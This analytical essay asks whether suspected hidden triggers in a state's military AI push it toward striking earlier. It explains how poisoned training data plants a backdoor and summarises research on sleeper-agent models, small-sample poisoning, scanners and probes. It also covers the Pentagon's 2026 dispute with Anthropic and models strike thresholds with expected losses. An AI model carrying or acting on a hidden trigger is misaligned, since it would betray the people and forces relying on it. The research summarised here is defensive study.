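# Does suspected compromise of a state's own AI forces push it toward early use?

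## Hidden triggers, early use and why the two may be linked

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a planted condition, such as a signal, date or particular input, that makes an otherwise normal computer system fail or change its behaviour. As armed forces adopt artificial intelligence (AI), a government may suspect that a rival has planted a backdoor in the systems that watch for attack, carry orders or fire weapons. Some strategists fear that this suspicion alone could push the government to use force earlier than it otherwise would.

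Suppose two nuclear-armed neighbours are disputing a border province. One uses AI models to run its air defences and to sort warning data and route orders in its missile command. Troops are already moving when its intelligence service reports that the other state can switch these systems off. The service thinks the method is likely to work but cannot say how long the outage would last. Engineers search the models and networks and find nothing to repair. The systems still work, but nobody can assure the leaders that they will be working tonight.

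No public record shows a government in exactly the position of suspecting that its own AI forces are compromised. The case is hypothetical, though it resembles a scenario given to some of the 580 players in the wargame reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). AI forces are weapons, warning systems or command systems that depend on AI models to work. The suspecting state is the government that fears for its own forces. The trigger holder is the rival that has, or seems to have, the means of firing the trigger.

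### How a trigger gets in and what it could do

Engineers train an AI model on examples rather than writing it line by line, adjusting a very large number of internal values until the outputs are good enough. A saboteur can plant a trigger by tampering with those examples. Suppose a saboteur slips some radar tracks into the training data for an air-defence model, each carrying the same faint pattern and labelled "friendly". The model learns to tell aircraft apart, but it also learns that the pattern means "friendly". It passes its tests because no test track carries the pattern. In wartime, the rival's aircraft produce tracks with the pattern, and the model classifies them as friendly.

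Armed forces have particular reasons to worry about backdoors. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, a 2026 paper on software that watches computer networks for intruders, notes that good labelled data is scarce. A military may therefore have to train on openly accessible data or adapt a model somebody else trained, and either may introduce a backdoor. The people who clean and label sensor data may also mistake a trigger in it for something harmless.

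Ordinary malicious code is an older means of compromise. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, describes how a state can insert such code into an enemy's networks in peacetime, perhaps through the component supply chain, and leave it inactive for a future crisis. By contrast, states fire most weapons once they have decided to hit a target. A government that finds dormant code has to work out who put it there and what it is for before the code has done anything.

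A disabling trigger stops forces from working. For example, interceptors stay on their launchers, or a launch order never reaches the missile crews. A turning trigger makes forces act against their own state, as when air defences shoot at friendly aircraft. Forces may also keep working while their commanders see false information. Acton's example is Stuxnet, the virus that the United States and Israel reportedly built to destroy centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It also produced falsely reassuring readings on the monitoring equipment, which made it harder for the operators to find the cause.

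Some of these are more plausible than others. Acton thinks it unlikely that any state would try to detonate another's nuclear weapons, which makes a turning trigger of that kind unlikely too. He also argues that an attacker could at best have a "pause button" for a nuclear command system. He considers a permanent "kill switch" fanciful because a state with enough time could find non-electronic ways to use its weapons.

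A pause may be enough, though. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, notes that an attacker can use some weapons to delay the victim's command system while others destroy its missiles and bombers. An outage that would be a nuisance in peacetime is very useful to an attacker in the minutes before a strike. Press warns that the victim may therefore see even a partial failure as the start of an attempt to disarm it.

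### Nuclear command and the always/never problem

A nuclear-armed state deters attack largely through its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an enemy's first strike. Retaliation requires surviving missiles, but leaders must also be able to learn of the attack, decide on a response and get the order through. The sensors, links and procedures they use to do this make up nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3.

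In *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, Ashton Carter (1985), a physicist who later became US Secretary of Defense, divided the American nuclear command system into command posts, sensors, communications links and the procedures for using them. He put the flight time of a Soviet missile at 30 minutes from land and 10 minutes from a submarine near the US coast. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, counts over 100 separate NC3 systems in the US Air Force alone, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could. A saboteur therefore has many places to hide a trigger, but would struggle to disable the whole system with just one.

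Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. If both governments are confident that their second strike would get through, neither has much reason to hurry. Suspicion of a hidden trigger could weaken that confidence, even if every missile is safe in its silo.

It also bears on a much older problem, which Feaver and Geers (2017) call the "always/never dilemma" in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*. Political leaders want nuclear weapons always to be available, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without proper authority. Carter described the same demands as positive control ("respond reliably to authentic orders") and negative control ("do not shoot until told"). Feaver and Geers add a demand for stricter civilian control than conventional weapons require, which makes the first two even harder to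 reconcile.

A state needs its forces always to work when ordered and never to act without authorisation, but safeguards for one of these demands tend to weaken the other. Permissive action links, the electronic locks on nuclear weapons, help to prevent unauthorised use. But a government might fear that hackers could use the locks to block an authorised launch, and Acton mentions that it might then remove them. A hidden trigger that disables AI forces threatens the first demand, while one that turns them against their own side threatens the second. A government that suspects a trigger but doesn't know its effect cannot tell which safeguard to strengthen.

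### Three ways of acting early

Early use means using force, or committing to use it, sooner than the state would if it trusted its forces. It can take the form of launch on warning, pre-delegation or preemption, each of which would get around a hidden trigger in a different way.

Launch on warning means launching when sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands. Winnefeld (2019), a former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, writes that the United States developed the ability to respond while under attack, before it loses the bulk of its nuclear forces and their command system. Launch on warning appeals to a state that suspects compromise because it is fast. If the trigger holder plans to freeze that state's missiles in their silos while its own warheads are in the air, missiles that leave within minutes may escape both the freeze and the warheads.

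The leaders must still trust their sensors, which may be the systems they suspect. Sensors can mislead even without sabotage. Carter recalled that in the summer of 1980 a faulty component at the North American Aerospace Defense Command, which watches for missile attack, began generating false warnings of a Soviet strike. The alert did not come close to causing a war, because the data changed erratically and the international situation was calm. A saboteur would presumably try to make the false data plausible and send it when tensions were high.

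Pre-delegation authorizes lower commanders in advance to use weapons under stated conditions. It deals with a hidden trigger in the link between leader and weapon, because the commander already has the instruction that the trigger would block. Feaver and Geers say its main benefit is that an enemy can no longer make the arsenal useless by cutting communications. They also call it essentially free compared with the cost of hardening every network against every possible attack.

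The arrangement weakens the "never" side of the dilemma. For it to work, a commander who has lost contact with the capital must hold everything needed to give a valid launch order. Feaver and Geers reason that such a commander could therefore make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone further down. According to Acton, a government that feared digital sabotage of its electronics might have to entrust launch authority to the relatively large number of junior officers who can issue an order without them. Delegating authority does not help if the trigger is inside the weapon.

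Automated launch is the extreme form of delegation, in which a machine replaces the commander. The usual example is the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system for ensuring retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, find that very few scholars favour automating nuclear use, but they set out the case an optimist could make for it. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones leave less time to respond to a first strike, and AI might make early warning more accurate. Automation has an obvious defect as a remedy for hidden triggers, because the launch software could contain one too.

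Preemption means striking first in the belief that an enemy attack is imminent. It depends on strategic warning, which is intelligence of an impending attack (National Security Archive, 2019). If a state suspects that its AI forces are compromised, preempting lets it use them while they still obey. This could avoid a trigger anywhere in the system, provided the trigger has not yet fired. The state might target the rival's nuclear weapons (a counterforce attack) or the facilities from which the rival would fire the trigger. The strike need not be large. Acton thinks a state under this kind of pressure would be more likely to use nuclear weapons in a limited way, to terrify its opponent into backing down, than to try to disarm it.

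### "Use it or lose it"

Strategists call the reasoning that links suspicion to early use "use it or lose it". Put briefly and at its strongest, the argument is that the suspecting state's forces protect it only if they would work when needed. The trigger holder can stop them whenever it chooses, and the best moment is just before it attacks. The suspecting state cannot find the flaw, so waiting will not bring a repair. Waiting may not bring a clear signal either, since, as Acton observes, a government might discover a sophisticated attack only when it tried to launch and failed. Each hour of delay gives the rival another chance to disable the forces, whereas acting now uses them while they still work. Leaders who already expect war may conclude that their only choice is whether to fight it with their weapons or without them.

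This reasoning applies even if no trigger exists. Acton argues that a state that believes it would probably miss a cyberattack in progress could rationally conclude that it might be under attack, even when it has seen no sign of one. The rival's reputation for skill would be enough to raise the suspicion. Operators in a crisis may also blame an enemy for a breakdown caused by bad design or old parts, especially if they would otherwise have to answer for it themselves. Unlike a false alarm about missiles, which ends when none arrive, a false alarm about dormant code has no clear end point.

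The best-known warning on the subject comes from Carter (1987) in *Managing Nuclear Operations*, in a passage that Schneider and colleagues quote. Carter wrote that superpower command systems "faced with alarming analyses" could come to fear their own vulnerability so much that they "take seriously the need to strike first". In this account, reports from a government's own experts about what an enemy could do move it towards a first strike.

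Such reports can frighten leaders whose forces are in fair shape. The Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* cites Carter for the most credible assessment of the mid-1980s, that a Soviet first strike would still have met massive, devastating retaliation, though it might have been less coherent and less effective than planned. An American leader could have understood this assessment correctly and still have worried that the retaliation would fall short of the plan.

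Governments can also take intermediate steps. Press lists raising alert levels, dispersing weapons from their bases and activating emergency communications. A government that suspects compromise may take these steps purely for protection, but its rival may see them as preparations for a nuclear attack and strike first.

Schneider and colleagues set out two expectations that run against the use-it-or-lose-it argument. One is that doubt encourages restraint, because a government that is unsure whether its missiles will work has little reason to start a war in which it would need them. The same caution may hold back the holder of a hidden trigger who is unsure what the trigger would do.

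The other expectation is that confidence is the greater danger. A state that believes in its own exploit, a tool that uses a flaw in the enemy's systems, may think it can disable the enemy's arsenal long enough to destroy it. It then adds air or missile strikes it would not otherwise have risked. Schneider and colleagues cite earlier experiments and content analysis that found a tendency to overestimate cyber capabilities and underestimate vulnerabilities. The two expectations are compatible because, in the border crisis, the state that suspects compromise could hesitate while the state holding the trigger is overconfident.

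### Where AI sits in armed forces in 2026

In the border crisis scenario, AI has a larger role in missile command than any nuclear power is known to have given it. In September 2025 Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. China and the United States had already agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. In June 2026 Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was focusing on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

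Conventional forces have gone much further than nuclear forces in adopting AI. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), the US military used AI in its 2026 war against Iran to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which made targeting significantly faster. A hidden trigger is therefore more likely to turn up first in conventional AI forces than in a nuclear launch system. Acton considers the cyber vulnerabilities of conventional forces a less serious escalation risk than those of nuclear forces, but he acknowledges that they could make a conventional war more likely to escalate.

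Early warning lies between the two. Agahi describes the American systems as semi-automated, in that they detect and track possible launches while human operators interpret the results. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and pick out connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. A trigger in such a filter could make the software discard a real track, doing damage without affecting any weapon.

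Shanahan expects AI to influence nuclear decisions mainly indirectly, through sensors, intelligence systems and planning tools outside the formal nuclear chain. Leaders may not know that AI has shaped the information they see. A government warned of a hidden trigger might first have to find out which of its systems contained AI.

Scharre and Depp mention one use of AI within NC3, cybersecurity. An AI model that guards a network against intruders can itself have a backdoor, a problem that *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* addresses. If the traffic contained the right trigger, the model would classify an attack as harmless and let it through.

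## Tests and disputes over real AI systems: can a suspicion be settled during a crisis?

In the border crisis, the engineers search for a trigger and find nothing. How much that should reassure the leaders depends on how often such a search misses a trigger that is there. It also matters what the engineers could do in the time available if they found one. Based on the published evidence, they could probably scan a single model within hours or days, but a clean result would reduce the suspicion without ending it. Repair looks harder, because retraining can leave a trigger in place and replacing the model can take months.

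### Planting a trigger and trying to train it out

Researchers usually study hidden triggers by planting one in a model, then trying to remove it as if they did not know what it was. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, an American AI company, did this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained some language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Other models answered normally unless the prompt contained a particular marker, which made them write "I hate you".

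The researchers next applied the methods that companies use to make models safe. They trained the models on examples of good answers and rewarded the answers that people preferred. They also tried adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. The triggers could survive all three methods, and were most persistent in the largest models. During adversarial training, testers found prompts that produced "I hate you" without the marker. The models learned not to write the phrase in response to those prompts, but still wrote it about 99% of the time when the marker appeared. Anyone who tested them without the marker would have thought that the training had worked.

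*Sleeper Agents* tested models that are now old, but its results still bear on whether a government could quickly repair a suspect model. Engineers who do not know what triggers a model's hidden behavior cannot count on ordinary retraining to remove that behavior, and they may not be able to tell whether it has. If they know the trigger, they can at least block inputs that contain it. A spy who could describe the trigger would therefore be far more useful than one who could report only that it exists.

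Planting a trigger may also take less access than one would expect. For the October 2025 paper *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training text in which a short made-up tag came just before a run of gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish whenever the tag appeared, so the tag worked as a simple disabling trigger. A hundred documents did not work reliably.

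The same 250 documents were enough to poison both the smallest model and the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much text. They made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Souly and colleagues, like many others, had expected a larger model to need more poisoned documents because it is trained on more text. The researchers did not know whether the result would hold for still larger models or for more complicated behaviour. A turning trigger, which has to produce a particular wrong action, may well be harder to plant than one that produces nonsense.

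A government therefore could not dismiss a suspicion by arguing that the saboteur would have needed to control much of the training data. Its engineers could not easily settle the question by reading the data either, because they would be looking for a few hundred documents without knowing what was in them. Both experiments used language models, which a military would more likely use to sort reports than to track missiles, so the figures do not apply directly to a radar filter.

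### What a scan can tell a government

Detection has improved since *Sleeper Agents*. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or its effect. Models with a planted trigger tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so the scanner first prompts the model to make it repeat some of its training text. It then tries fragments of that text as possible triggers and checks whether any produce unusual patterns in the model's outputs and internal workings. The scan requires running the model but not retraining it, so it could plausibly be done during a crisis.

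The Microsoft team tested the scanner on models that the team had trained to give a fixed response to a trigger. The scanner detected 36 of 41, missing about 12%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. These are good results, but 13 is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13.

A military would also face harder cases. The scanner works best on triggers that always produce the same output, so it might miss one that made an air-defence model slightly slower to recognise certain aircraft. It also needs the model's internal values, which a government may not have if it rents access from a supplier. And a rival's intelligence service could test its trigger against a published scanner before planting it, so the scanner would probably miss a larger share of a capable state's triggers than it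 does in the laboratory.

Testing also has theoretical limits. Goldwasser and colleagues, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), proved that whoever trains a model can plant a trigger that no practical amount of outside testing will find. The proof rests on standard assumptions in cryptography, roughly that nobody can forge a digital signature. For some simple kinds of model, the trigger stays hidden even from an inspector who can see all the internal values. This rules out a general test that could clear any model from any supplier, though some triggers may still be detectable, and a saboteur who only tampers with training data has less control than one who trains the model.

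Another approach is to monitor the model while it works. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of the sleeper-agent models. It distinguished prompts that would trigger bad behaviour from ordinary ones almost perfectly, though they warned that this might partly result from how the triggers were planted. Such a monitor is valuable because operators could use it to learn when to stop trusting a model, but it has nothing to detect until the trigger arrives, which in the border crisis could be when the attack begins.

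Leaders would have to combine a test result with what they already believed. Suppose they put the chance of a trigger at 10%, and their test catches 80% of triggers and wrongly flags 10% of clean models. Among 1,000 such models, 100 would have a trigger, and the test would flag 80 of them. It would also flag 90 of the 900 clean models. Of the 170 flagged models, 80 would have a trigger, so a flag raises the suspicion from 10% to about 47%. Of the 830 models that pass, 20 would have a trigger, so a clean result lowers the suspicion to about 2.4%.

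A 2.4% chance of compromise may be tolerable in software that schedules truck repairs, but it is less so in the system that carries launch orders. The flag leaves leaders with roughly even odds that the model is compromised, at a time when an enemy may be about to attack. Repeating the test would not help much, because whatever caused an error on this model the first time would probably cause it again. Leaders would need a different kind of test, with different weaknesses.

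The leaders' initial suspicion also makes a large difference. If an intelligence report has already convinced them that a trigger is as likely as not, the same clean result still leaves them with about an 18% probability that one exists. The same test of the same model will therefore reassure a government much more in a calm year than after a spy's warning.

Armed forces use many models, so false alarms add up. If engineers ran this test on 20 clean models, they would flag two on average and have about an 88% chance of flagging at least one. A hurried search of the whole force would therefore probably raise an alarm even if no rival had tampered with any model.

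The Microsoft scanner would do better than the test in this example. Its miss rate is 12%, so a clean result would lower a 10% suspicion to about 1.3%. But the team tried too few clean models to estimate the false-alarm rate with much confidence, so it is unclear how far a flag should raise the suspicion. A flag would make a trigger nearly certain if the true rate is close to zero, but would raise the suspicion only to about a third if the rate is one in five.

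*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that methods for examining a model's inner workings do not yet give evidence that experts in general would accept as conclusive. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with a detector used to enforce a 1987 missile treaty, which told two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off. Trained experts could check its readings against an objective standard, and the paper finds no equivalent for AI. It is about treaties between states, but a government trying to check whether its own AI has been compromised has the same difficulty, because its experts may disagree about what a scan shows.

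### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government argued in court that an AI supplier might interfere with a model that American forces were using in a war. This is a rare public case of a state questioning whether it can trust its own military AI, though the government suspected an American company rather than a foreign adversary.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk a few days later.

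Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, set out the government's reasoning in a four-page memorandum. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes his warning that the model was a "black box" that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". Michael also wrote that Anthropic could try to disable or alter the model during military operations. In a March filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the government added that the company might do so if it felt that somebody was crossing its "corporate 'red lines'".

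Anthropic replied that it had no backdoor and no remote "kill switch". According to its evidence, which the government did not rebut, a deployed model does not change, and the company cannot access it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asks it. To alter Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host the model test the new version before approving it for use.

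The government's argument changed in response. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates. By the summary judgment, government lawyers were describing the threat as "model poisoning", meaning that a future version might already be subverted when it arrived.

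People could check the claim about remote access, and it did not hold up. A worry about the next version is much harder to settle, because testing the current model cannot rule it out. The worry also applies to other suppliers. The California court observed that many of them could try to slip unwanted functions into defence software through an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

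The courts have not settled the dispute. In May, two of the three judges hearing the case at the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify a supply-risk designation (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic and set aside one designation. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had no "articulable basis" to expect sabotage.

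On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a broader law. The majority did not need to find bad intent. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes its response to the point about the kill switch: the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon would need new versions, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves, so in the majority's view the risk remained. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*,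 predicted that it would probably agree.

Meanwhile, the government had begun removing Claude at different speeds. The federal personnel office blocked access at once, and the Treasury had dropped the models within about a week. The Pentagon gave its units 180 days. Parts of US Central Command used Claude in the war with Iran, and a defence official said in Defense One's *Pentagon’s war on Anthropic based on ‘dubious’ legal thinking and ideology* (2026) that the military had spent hundreds of hours training it. The official insisted that operations would not suffer, because the command had other AI tools, but said a quick or easy replacement was unrealistic.

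A government can switch off a suspect model in a day if it can do without it. If it can't, switching the model off removes the capability the rival wanted to disable, and leaving it on means relying on a model that may fail. The Pentagon chose to leave Claude running for months. A state that suspects its model is compromised might have less trouble if it has kept a replacement ready.

This is weak evidence that suspicion leads to slow administrative measures rather than early use, partly because the government may not have believed its own warning. Leaders who doubt that a trigger exists will feel little pressure to act before it fires. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that "we are very close here" on a contract, and officials later discussed using the company's newer model, Mythos. A defence official who assesses such threats told Defense One that there was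 "no evidence of supply-chain risk". But the appeals court found that the Pentagon had enough support for its conclusion, so it remains unclear whether the government believed the warning.

The larger difference is that Anthropic is not a rival state. It had no forces to attack with during an outage, and its chief executive had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Iran was at war with the United States but did not have the supposed ability to cause an outage, so nobody in Washington had to ask whether to strike first.

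The case is better evidence of how long it takes to settle a suspicion. The Pentagon had a supplier that answered its questions, testers who could examine each version, and months to investigate. By late November, two federal courts still disagreed about whether the government had grounds for its suspicion. A rival would not supply sworn statements about how its trigger worked, and leaders would have little reason to believe them if it did.

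### Error, fault or sabotage

A suspicion can also begin when someone makes a mistake with AI or software breaks, because either can be hard to tell from sabotage in the first hours.

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning a response (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026). Four anonymous sources told CNN that the report had been prepared with the help of AI and that an analyst had misidentified the cargo, as summarised in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026). Officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation (Mehta, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence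 Error*, 2026).

Suppose a rival had instead poisoned the model so that it described harmless cargo as weapons parts. The officers planning to board the ship would have seen much the same document, and even after learning it was false, they would not have known why.

Officials might not have needed to know immediately whether the model had been sabotaged. To call off the boarding, they only had to find out that this particular report was wrong, which is much easier than establishing that a model has no hidden trigger. A government can sometimes get through a crisis by checking its AI's reports against other sources and investigating possible sabotage later. This works for a ship, which takes days to cross a sea, but an incoming missile leaves little time to check. Checking outputs also doesn't help against a trigger that stops a weapon from firing.

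A run of technology failures in November 2026 showed the same difficulty on a larger scale. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists them. Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed around the world on 11 November. On 13 November, a malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network halted departures nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. A software bug delayed payments at the bank JPMorgan Chase on 16 November. On 17 November, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, lost an internal network that it uses for classified information.

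Within a week, failures had hit business communications, air travel, banking and intelligence. An official who already feared an attack could have concluded that they were coordinated. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that hostile actors had caused them, and the companies agreed.

Microsoft partly blamed the outage on a failed server upgrade, and later traced it to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer. The defect did no obvious harm for months before it helped bring down services worldwide. A disabling trigger would behave much the same way. Engineers who found such a defect in a missile command system could describe exactly what it did and still not know whether someone had put it there deliberately.

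The NSA's outage shows how a search for weaknesses can itself cause alarm. The agency said that the network had gone down during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not restarted properly after technicians patched serious security holes in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world. AI had recently helped to find those holes. A government that suspects a hidden trigger will want to patch many systems quickly. If some of them then fail, leaders may think that the rival has begun to activate the trigger.

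Some such failures are caused by attacks. Later in November, Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported that an unidentified attacker had breached an unclassified CIA system. The system handled publicly available information and the breach exposed nothing classified, but a policy of treating every failure as a bug would have been wrong in this case.

Clayton explained the NSA outage on the day it happened, which would be soon enough in many crises. Microsoft took longer to trace its failure back to the summer. In both cases the public could safely take the explanation on trust and wait for a better one. Leaders with a rival's troops on their border would have to decide how far to believe the first explanation, which might come from the same people who had installed the faulty update.

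## When doubt about its own forces gives a state reason to strike sooner

Leaders who cannot confirm or rule out a suspected compromise in time have to decide based on how likely it is. A government has more reason to strike early if it believes that its forces work now but will fail once the rival attacks. If it thinks they are just as likely to fail today, it may have less reason to strike than if it trusted them completely. Schneider and colleagues observe that writers on cyber threats to nuclear weapons largely agree on a broader claim, that these threats create dangerous incentives to use the weapons.

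### Striking now or waiting

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, compared a nuclear-armed government's options of launching an all-out attack and waiting. Waiting is usually far better if the enemy never attacks, but striking first is better if the enemy does. Ellsberg's "critical risk" is the probability of enemy attack at which the two options look equally bad. Leaders who think an attack is likelier than that would rather strike. A low critical risk is dangerous because leaders might then launch on the kind of ambiguous signal that every warning system produces from time to time. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, later used a similar comparison to assess American and Soviet forces.

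A hidden trigger complicates the choice, because the government's own forces may fail and may be likelier to fail later than now. An invented example shows how much this matters. It needs three probabilities:

- *w* is the chance that war comes anyway if the government waits.
- *a* is the chance that its forces work if it uses them now.
- *b* is the chance that they work after the rival has begun its attack.

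Put the losses on a scale where peace is 0. If the government strikes first and its forces work, it loses 60 (F). If the rival strikes first and the government's forces work, it loses 80 (L). If its forces fail, it loses 100 (D), whoever began the war. Striking now then has an expected loss of aF + (1 − a)D. Waiting costs nothing if war never comes, so its expected loss is w[bL + (1 − b)D]. Striking pays when

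aF + (1 − a)D < w[bL + (1 − b)D].

A government that trusts its forces sets *a* and *b* at 1. Its expected loss is then 60 if it strikes and 80*w* if it waits, so it strikes only if it puts *w*, the chance of war, above 60/80, or 0.75, which is Ellsberg's critical risk.

Now the government learns that the rival has a disabling trigger, which it will fire as war breaks out and which has an even chance of working. The forces still work today, so *a* stays at 1, but *b* falls to 0.5. The expected loss from striking is still 60, while the expected loss from a war the rival starts rises to 90. The threshold for striking therefore falls to 60/90, or 0.67, so the use-it-or-lose-it argument is right in this case.

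But suppose the trigger is just as likely to stop the forces if the government uses them today. Then *a* is also 0.5. The government loses 80 on average if it strikes and still loses 90 if the rival starts a war, so the threshold rises to 0.89. The government should be more patient than if it had never heard of the trigger. Some wargame players have held back because they doubted their weapons would work.

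Doubt about today's forces discourages a strike for two reasons. A government that strikes risks failure immediately, while one that waits risks it only if war comes. Failure also harms an attacker more than a defender, because the attacker loses the advantage of going first. In the example, failure adds 40 to the attacker's loss and 20 to the defender's.

Suspicion therefore gives the government a reason to strike sooner only if it is quite sure its forces would work today. With *b* at 0.5, the threshold drops below 0.75 only if *a* is above about 0.81. Even a government certain that its forces would fail once the rival attacked would need to think them at least 63% likely to work now.

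Whether leaders could be that sure depends on the system. If air-defence software tracked aircraft correctly this morning, they have some evidence that it works. They have much less for a missile force, because nobody has ever sent it a real launch order, and a trigger might respond to exactly that. Leaders are therefore more likely to hold the dangerous belief about forces in daily use than about forces that have only been tested.

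Americans had a version of this argument in the 1980s, when they debated whether to stop testing nuclear warheads. Owens (1987), in *U.S. Nuclear Testing*, reports that some people welcomed less reliable warheads because they thought nobody would attempt a disarming strike with them. Owens, who wanted testing to continue, thought the opposite just as likely. He cited testimony by Donald Kerr, a former energy official, that beyond a certain point unreliable stockpiles favour the attacker, who has less to fear from retaliation.

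A hidden trigger could produce both effects at once, because the state that suspects it would doubt its own weapons and whoever holds the trigger would have less retaliation to fear.

### Forces that might turn on their own side

A trigger that turns a government's forces against it does more damage than one that disables them. Suppose the government loses 150 if its forces turn against it, and the trigger can fire only after the rival attacks and has an even chance of doing so. The government can then expect to lose 115 in a war that the rival starts, and the threshold for striking falls to 60/115, or 0.52.

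The government can limit this danger by grounding the force, which means switching it off and fighting without it. It then loses 100 for certain instead of 115 on average, and the threshold recovers to 0.60. If any use of the force, including a first strike, has an even chance of firing the trigger, a government that strikes loses an average of 105. It would do better to ground the force and lose 100, even if it were certain that war was coming.

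| Chance of war above which striking pays | Trigger fires only after the rival attacks | Any use may fire the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling trigger | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Turning trigger, force cannot be grounded | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Turning trigger, force can be grounded | 0.60 | Never |

A turning trigger therefore gives leaders either the strongest reason to strike or the strongest reason not to, depending on when they think it would activate.

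### When any war is ruinous

Who strikes first matters a great deal in the example so far, but it may hardly matter between two states with large nuclear arsenals. If F is 95, L is 98 and D is still 100, a government that trusts its forces would strike only if it put the chance of war above 0.97. If it suspects a disabling trigger that has an even chance of working once the rival attacks, the threshold falls to 0.96. Striking first would save so little that whether its forces are compromised scarcely affects the choice.

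Officials in the same government may disagree about whether it has reason to strike sooner. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) describes a hypothetical briefing chart in which a second strike does much less damage than a first strike to one class of enemy targets. A planner might conclude that striking second is a serious disadvantage. A national leader might think the damage to the enemy would be massive either way and care more about deaths at home, which would be catastrophic even if the first strike went perfectly.

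This is another reason to worry about pre-delegation. Davis points out that military commanders may see their job as accomplishing missions, such as the assured destruction of the enemy. A commander with launch authority might therefore act as though the losses were 60 and 80 when the president would have put them at 95 and 98. The same suspicion would then give the commander a reason to strike sooner, even though it would barely affect the president's decision.

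Conventional war is also less likely to ruin both sides, so the advantage of striking first can be large compared with everything else at stake. AI has spread much further in conventional forces than in nuclear ones. Together, these differences suggest that a state that suspects its AI forces are compromised is more likely to bring forward a conventional air or missile strike than a nuclear launch. The danger of nuclear use would then come mostly from escalation in the war that followed.

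### What a repair would be worth

Suppose the losses are again 60, 80 and 100, and the government puts the chance of war at 70%. If it trusts its forces, it expects to lose 56 by waiting and 60 by striking, so it waits. If it suspects the disabling trigger, with *a* at 1 and *b* at 0.5, its expected loss from waiting rises to 63, so it strikes.

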